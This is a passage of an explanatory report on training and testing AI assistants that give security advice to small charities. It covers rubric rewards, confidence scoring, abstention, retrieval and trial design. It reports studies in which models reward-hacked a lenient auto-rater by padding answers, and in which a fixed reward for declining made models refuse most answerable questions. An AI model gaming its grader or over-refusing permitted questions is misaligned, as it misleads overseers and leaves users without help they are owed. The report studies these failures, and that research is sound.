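| A judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
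| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as human-written ones. People should still write the rubrics for the test, where a few hundred questions are enough. But these experiments trained on thousands of questions, and no panel of security experts will write that many rubrics for charities. The experts could check a smaller number of answers and facts, and a model could draft the training rubrics from those.

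Some of the improvement may not be real. GPT-4o-mini assigned the rewards during training and also graded the study's main tests, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

### Writing to please the auto-rater

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), who also work at Scale AI, like Gunjal and colleagues, measured this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers, then had three stronger models recheck the grades. At regular intervals, they took the rubric points the model had just started to earn and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

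GPT-4o-mini tended to give credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. Suppose a security rubric has the criterion "tells the charity to phone the supplier on a number already on file". A lenient automatic grader might accept "always verify payment requests", but a bookkeeper could follow that advice by replying to the fraudulent email requesting payment.

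A better auto-rater helped a lot. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports another improvement on medical tasks from explicitly checking that the answer contains the required information and from adapting the rubrics during training.

But even a good auto-rater can't make up for a bad rubric. When the three stronger models judged the medical answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

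The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding something, so the model could score higher just by adding more to its answers. A model trained this way on "How do we protect ourselves?" might learn to give the eight-person charity 30 tasks.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights and adding penalties, but didn't try either. The rubric for the 90-day password question already gives 8 of its 18 points (44%) to avoiding errors. For questions about priorities, experts could add a large penalty for any plan that needs more than the manager's 24 hours a year. If the answer has to give the hours for each task, ordinary software can add them up. The auto-rater would then only have to check that the estimates are realistic.

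Developers can also stop training earlier. With GPT-4o-mini as the auto-rater, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign by comparing how likely the model was to write a given answer with and without the rubric. When that gap stopped closing, the real improvement had roughly stopped too. This has worked only in their medical and science experiments, so a security team should also have experts read some answers without the rubric.

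### Rewarding honest confidence

A rubric can reward an answer for sounding suitably cautious, but it doesn't teach the model how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and used this reward:

correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part after the first minus sign is the Brier score.

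| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| None (ordinary right-or-wrong scoring) | 1 | 0 |

If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the model scores p² on average by stating p as its confidence, and less by stating any other number. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% averages 0.36 and one that states 95% averages 0.24. Because p² rises with p, the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

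The logarithmic score, another common way to reward honest probabilities, lacks this second property. The honest 60% answer would average −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get a higher score of 0. Training could therefore teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose and report no confidence in them.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs to read. Answering required facts from two paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions. The trained model was right 62.1% of the time, almost the same as one trained on right-or-wrong scoring (63.0%). Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model.

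The model trained this way did less well on six sets of unfamiliar questions, where its stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.21). This was still better than the untrained model (0.40) and the one trained on right-or-wrong scoring (0.46). Security questions would probably be unfamiliar too unless developers included them in the training. Researchers are still working on the method. For example, *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

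Applying this to security advice would take extra work, because an answer to a charity contains several claims and Damani and colleagues asked for only one confidence figure per answer. The training program would have to split each answer into claims, get a confidence figure for each and compare it with the answer set. For contested claims, it could compare the figure with the experts' votes. The manager doesn't need to see these figures, but an assistant could use them to decide what to look up, for example by checking every claim below 90%.

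### Hedging everything

A model that answers "it depends" to every question is rarely wrong, so careless training could easily produce one. The confidence reward partly prevents this, because the Brier score penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence. A model could still report 95% confidence privately and write a vague answer, so the rubric also has to penalise vagueness about settled points.

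Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" needs more care. Gao and colleagues tested a common version that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 on general-knowledge questions.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed reward for declining | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
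| Gao and colleagues' method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

With the fixed reward, Llama declined more than half of the questions, and Qwen2.5 declined 83%. This happens because a weak model's early attempts at a question are often a mix of wrong answers and refusals. Refusals then always earn more than the group's average reward, so training reinforces them before the model has learned which questions it can answer.

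Gao and colleagues reward a refusal only if all of the model's other attempts at the question failed. If any attempt was right, a refusal is penalised as much as a wrong answer. In an initial phase, part of the training uses the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so that the model first learns to answer what it can.

Their version of Llama gave fewer right answers than the one trained only on right-or-wrong scoring, but its wrong answers fell from 43.7% to 16.7%. That trade-off suits a manager who can't tell which answers are wrong. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that search for information, reducing the reward for refusing to answer when the model refuses too often.

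These remedies have been tried only on questions with one short correct answer. In security advice, "I don't know" alone would leave the manager stuck. The rubric could give credit for "I don't know which menu this is in" only if the answer also names the setting and the help page to check, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Looking facts up

A model can also look up facts in documents when asked a question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Islam and colleagues built a system like this for small firms, using 31 PDFs that included Australian government guidance, industry surveys and academic papers. Their software cut the documents into overlapping passages of about 500 words and turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It did the same with each question, then gave the model the question and the passages whose numbers were closest to the question's.

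Retrieval clearly corrected one answer. When asked for the Australian phone number for urgent reports of cyber incidents, Qwen gave "1800 CYBER REPORT" without the documents and the official hotline with them. Across the test questions, retrieval raised the similarity of Mistral's answers to the reference answers from 82% to 92%, and of Llama's from 74% to 89%.

But a similar answer isn't necessarily a good one. Even with retrieval, the answers covered less than half of the reference answers' main points. The paper also reports a hallucination rate of 0.28%, but all six of its hallucination figures also appear under a different measure, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

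Retrieval can also lead a model off topic. When Islam and colleagues asked how businesses can use customer feedback, the model without documents suggested listening to it, analysing it and acting on it, while the one with documents wrote about confidentiality and professional conduct. They count the second answer as an improvement, even though it answers a different question.

Their simple search did better than a more elaborate system that stored facts and the connections between them, probably because the collection was so small. A charity's assistant could therefore start with a modest set of pages, as long as somebody maintains them. Each page should name the person responsible for it and give the dates of its last and next checks. The store of facts behind the answer set already needs this information, so the assistant could use the same store.

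The assistant also has to recognise when to look something up. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a company or product name in the question could be the signal, since GPT-4 did worse on those questions. They also recommend relying on sources for menu steps and contact details. GPT-4 gave email addresses in six of its answers, and none of the addresses worked.

A collection restricted to 31 documents would keep out most sales pages, but it couldn't cover every email provider. It seems reasonable to let the assistant use a provider's help pages to find a setting, but not to decide whether the charity should buy a more expensive plan.

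### What to train and what to look up

Developers can correct a page in minutes, but retraining a model takes much longer. It makes sense to train only what should stay true.

| Part of the answer | Where it should come from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the verdict first, stopping after a few tasks, asking before a risky change | Training against rubrics | These are habits, which the model needs for every question |
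| Principles, such as phoning a known number before changing bank details | Training against rubrics | They should stay correct for years |
| How firmly to state each claim | Training on stated confidence | The model needs practice on questions with known answers |
| Advice that needs a yearly review, such as preferring passkeys | Training, plus a check against a dated page | A new standard could change it |
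| Menus, deadlines, prices and phone numbers | Look-up | They can change at any time, and models remember rare ones badly |

Some of the habits may not need training. Lit and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people used a security chatbot for several days, and more carefully written instructions made its advice more effective. Anyone who trains a model on security advice should also test a model without that training, using good instructions. If the two do equally well, the instructions are the better choice because they are far easier to change.

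The main risk in training is that the model learns advice that later becomes outdated. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that this can happen after experts write the rubric for it. Testers can remove an outdated criterion the same day, but a model rewarded for saying "install serious fixes within 14 days" may keep giving that deadline until somebody retrains it.

Developers could prevent this by varying the facts during training. One question might come with a page that gives the deadline as 14 days, another with a page that gives 7, and a third with a page that gives 3. The model would be rewarded for answering with the figure on the page. If it had memorised 14, it would be right only a third of the time, so it would have to learn to read the page. Damani and colleagues did something fairly similar when they removed paragraphs, which taught their model to be less confident when information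 was missing. But they didn't change the facts, and the idea seems untested for security advice.

### When the official page is wrong

A model that has learned to rely on the page it is given will also repeat official advice that is out of date. Preferring the newest page only sometimes prevents this, because a recent date may show only that somebody republished the page. It works for German password guidance, where the BSI's 2020 advice is newer than the 2019 version, but not for public Wi-Fi, where the FCC's old warning was on a page dated one day after the hacklore letter that rejected it.

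The assistant should go by the date an expert last checked the claim. If the experts behind the answer set have marked a claim as decayed, the assistant should follow their label over the official page and briefly mention the disagreement in case the manager finds that page later. When two official bodies disagree and the experts haven't yet looked at the question, the assistant can give both positions and alert the person who maintains the collection.

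Training a model to overrule official sources on its own judgement would be risky. The model would sometimes be right about a page like the FCC's, but it might also dismiss a correct new deadline because thousands of older pages give a different one.

Islam and colleagues didn't test how their system handles outdated documents. This could be tested with little effort by adding ten superseded official pages to the collection, asking questions that those pages answer wrongly, and counting how often the assistant repeats the old advice. The test should also include ten new pages that correctly contradict older advice, because an assistant that ignored every surprising page would otherwise pass.

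## How would we know that better answers make organisations safer?

A model trained on checked answers could score well on a rubric without making the eight-person charity any safer. For the charity to become safer, the manager has to ask about the right thing, understand the answer, change the setting correctly and keep it that way when staff leave and phones break. The setting also has to stop an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

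Losses at each step add up. Suppose 60% of managers ask a question that brings up MFA, 90% of those get a correct answer, 80% of those understand it, 50% of those act on it, and 80% of those still have MFA working six months later. With these invented figures, 17% of all managers end up with working MFA. Raising the accuracy of the answers from 90% to 99% would increase that only to 19%, while getting 75% of managers to act instead of 50% would increase it to 26%. Somebody who tests only the answers could spend years making them more accurate when helping more managers act on them would do more good.

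### Good models, worse results with people

The best evidence of this gap comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge.

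On their own, the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and were better at naming conditions.

| Stage | Cases in which a relevant condition came up |
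|---|---|
| The model alone, with the full scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| The model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 35% |

Part of the loss happened because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss came afterwards, when the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones.

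Tests without real users didn't predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to real people's.

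The trial supports testing security assistants with real managers, who will leave out facts that an expert would include. It doesn't show that chatbots are useless for security. The models date from 2024, and the participants only imagined their symptoms. The comparison with security is closest when something has already gone wrong. A bookkeeper who writes "our email is acting strangely" may not think to mention typing a password into an odd page yesterday. The comparison is weaker for a task such as turning on MFA, because the manager can see on the screen whether it worked and go back to the assistant if it didn't.

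### Do people follow the advice?

Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh tested this with ordinary users' security questions in *Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?* (2025). They gave 51 people a GPT-4 assistant in their browser for ten days. For one group, they instructed the assistant to write for a non-expert and explain the risks of ignoring its advice. Participants reviewed the assistant's answers each evening, and reported following the advice in 51% of answers written with the instruction and 40% of those written without it.

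That difference is less reliable than it looks. Participants had to ask two questions a day, and some admitted inventing questions to meet the quota. The groups started equal in size but ended with 19 and 32 people, so dropouts may have affected the result. The researchers also treated more than 1,000 answers as independent, although each person rated about 20. If each person's ratings are even moderately correlated (0.2), chance could explain the 11-point gap.

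A bigger concern is which advice people followed. One participant asked whether to clear an iPhone's cache for security. The version with the extra instruction recommended it and listed the "risks of not clearing cache", and the participant said this made them much more likely to do it. Clearing stored browsing data does little for security, so the instruction had made ineffective advice more persuasive. A trial that measured only how often people followed the assistant's advice would have counted this as a success.

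People seem willing to follow chatbots' advice in other areas too. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. The figure stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. But this group's well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, so some people may say they followed advice when they didn't.

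Experience might teach people when to distrust an assistant, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot later persuaded people 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time. The puzzles were hard enough that most people were close to guessing, which probably made them easier to sway. Charity managers are often close to guessing about security too, and they rarely find out whether the advice they got was right.

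People reject some bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But people's trust in advice doesn't always match what they do. In the sabotaged-chatbot experiment by Lit and colleagues, one participant doubted the bad password advice but still chose a password made from the names of a person and a pet. Another said they trusted the advice not to encrypt a laptop, then encrypted it anyway. The researchers could see some of these contradictions because they had logs of what participants did on the computer.

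### A trial for small organisations

Trials of security advice for small firms have mostly measured outcomes that are easier to measure than security. Greenwell (2019), in *Engaging small business in cyber safe practice*, registered an Australian trial of different formats for official advice, such as plain text and an interactive quiz. Its main outcome was how well people sorted three emails into genuine and fake. This tests knowledge on one day and can't show whether anyone turned on automatic updates.

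A better trial would randomly assign small organisations to one of three groups:

1. A standard assistant.
2. An improved assistant, which uses the same underlying model and looks identical, but has the training, instructions and dated sources under test.
3. An official checklist, such as the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit.

The first comparison shows whether the improvements matter, and the researchers should name it as the main one before they start. The study includes the checklist because an assistant that does worse than a free government website is of little use. If funders also want to know whether any of the three kinds of help is better than none, a fourth group could wait 180 days before getting help.

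Managers should ask their own questions in their own words. If researchers gave them a well-written prompt, the study would skip the step where much of the information was lost in the medical trial.

After 30 days, the researchers would check each organisation's settings through scans and account records. They would check again after 180 days, because people leave, buy new phones and turn off annoying prompts. Whoever checks the settings shouldn't know which group the organisation is in. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends the reporting standard for medical trials, which also requires researchers to explain how they assigned participants and why any dropped out.

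The analysis should include every organisation in its original group, even those that never opened the assistant. For example, in a Chinese hospital trial, Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments, across more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. These users were more often young, male and employed, so comparing them with everyone else would have mixed up the chatbot's effect with these differences.

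Shared IT providers can also make the groups harder to compare. If one provider looks after ten charities in different groups, it may make the same improvement for all ten. The researchers could avoid this by assigning all of a provider's clients to the same group, but they would then need more organisations.

A scan may also find a flaw too dangerous to leave unreported for six months. The researchers should record it as a failure and then tell the organisation, whichever group it is in. This will make the groups more alike by day 180, but it would be wrong to leave a clinic exposed to get cleaner data.

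### Why incidents are a poor first measure

It seems obvious to count incidents, since preventing them is the point. The trouble is that serious incidents are rare. Suppose 4% of organisations with the standard assistant have one in a year, and the improved assistant reduces this to 3%. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.04 and p₂ is 0.03. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real. So

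n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 5,300

The trial would compare about 212 incidents in one group with 159 in the other. Three groups would need nearly 16,000 organisations to take part for a full year. If the trial counted incidents over only 180 days, the rates would be about 2% and 1.5%, and each group would need about 10,800 organisations.

Recruiting 16,000 organisations would be very hard. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that tests ways to change behaviour, offered small firms a free website security scan through a newsletter with more than 85,000 recipients. Fewer than 1% signed up. At that rate, recruiting 16,000 organisations would take more than 1.6 million invitations. A planned study of a security game for small firms in Dorset also fell well short of its target. *Scalable Cyber Interventions Accelerating Productivity Practice for SMEs* (Pleva and Robson,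 2020) attributes the shortfall to Covid restrictions.

A fall from 4% to 3% is also optimistic. Suppose MFA reduces an organisation's incidents by 30%, which is roughly what the insurance broker's ratio of 1.44 would imply if the relationship were causal. If the improved assistant raised the share of organisations with MFA from 40% to 55%, incidents would fall only from 4% to about 3.8%. Detecting that difference would take well over 100,000 organisations in each group.

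A trial of a security assistant needs a control group because the measured rate of cyber crime can change from one year to the next without any trial. In the British survey by DSIT and the Home Office, the share of businesses hit by cyber crime other than phishing was 4% one year and 3% the next, with no trial under way. The survey treats this as no real change, but an AI company that had launched a security assistant in between could have claimed credit for the drop.

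Even a huge trial could mislead if it relied on organisations to report their own incidents. A good assistant teaches people to notice strange sign-ins, so the group given better answers might report more incidents because it noticed more of them.

### What to measure first

Settings change far more often than incidents happen. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of organisations with MFA on every email account takes about 170 organisations per group. Recruiting 250 per group would allow for missing data. If low use of the assistant halved the rise, each group would need about 680.

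A control group is essential because organisations' security might improve even without better answers. DSIT and the Home Office found that the share of micro businesses requiring two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43% in one year.

| Measure | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MFA on every email account | The email provider's administrator report | Leaves out the bank and the donor database |
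| Exposed services and outdated website software | A scan from outside, with permission | Many charities expose almost nothing, and the scan can't see laptops |
| Automatic updates | Device records, or a short remote check | Misses trustees' own devices |
| Logins of people who have left | The account list compared with the staff list | Somebody has to supply an accurate staff list |
| A backup that works | An adviser watches the manager restore one file | The appointment may prompt the manager to fix the backup |
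| Phoning suppliers about new bank details | A pretend request, agreed beforehand with a trustee | Tests one day, and can embarrass the bookkeeper |

The last row is the hardest to measure, because no scan can detect an office habit, but it is probably the most valuable. A trial that left it out would favour whichever assistant gave the most advice about settings.

None of these measures proves that an organisation is safer. Strong evidence supports MFA, so more MFA very probably means fewer stolen accounts. It is much less certain that having fewer open ports will reduce losses for a charity that had hardly any losses to begin with. The researchers should report each measure separately, because a single "security score" would let five trivial improvements outweigh a missing backup.

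The trial could also test the rubrics. If assistants with higher rubric scores don't lead to better settings, the experts are rewarding the wrong things.

A company that already has data on security incidents might later run a study of them. Google and Microsoft each sell an AI assistant and business email, so they could randomly vary the assistant's advice and, with customers' permission, see which accounts attackers took over. They would be judging their own products, so outsiders should approve the plan in advance and check the results.

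### Harm that a good average can hide

An assistant can make people feel safer without making them safer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes one study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and another in which people with AI access checked facts less and did worse on medical questions. A trial can test for this by asking each manager whether every email account has MFA, then checking the records to find the share who wrongly said yes. If that share rises, the assistant may be doing harm even if settings improve on average, because managers who believe the job is done have no reason to look again.

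Wasted money and time are easy to overlook because they don't show up in a scan. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) reports that people and chatbots giving mental health advice are far more likely to suggest doing something extra than stopping something. Security advice also tends to add tasks or purchases. In the browser study, one participant learned from the assistant that phones could have antivirus software and decided to "grab one". Researchers should record what each organisation bought and how many hours it spent, and ask whether it stopped doing anything useless. If 1% of Britain's roughly 5.5 million small organisations each bought an unnecessary VPN at £384 a year, they would waste about £21 million annually.

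The hardest side effect to detect is many organisations making the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 charities each ask a different adviser, and each adviser has a 5% chance of being wrong about a setting. The number of charities that get it wrong will almost always be close to 500. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 95% chance that none of them gets it wrong and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average is still 500, but an attacker who discovers the shared mistake can use it against all 10,000 charities. Their insurers and IT providers would then have to handle all the calls for help in the same week.

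In the hospital trial, a shared tendency affected real decisions. The chatbot attached warnings to most mentions of medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%, though most never used it. Chen and colleagues blame AI companies' fear of legal liability, which is plausible, but they didn't test other explanations. They also couldn't say whether patients were better off. A security assistant with a similar tendency might send thousands of charities to paid consultants for settings they could have changed themselves.

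A trial with 250 organisations per group can reveal a tendency like this, but it can't show what happens when a million organisations share it. It would be safer for an AI company to release each new version to a small share of users first and compare their settings with everyone else's before releasing it more widely. The company should also keep a way to contact people who received advice that later proved wrong. Correcting the model helps charities that ask later, but it doesn't alert those that already followed the old advice.
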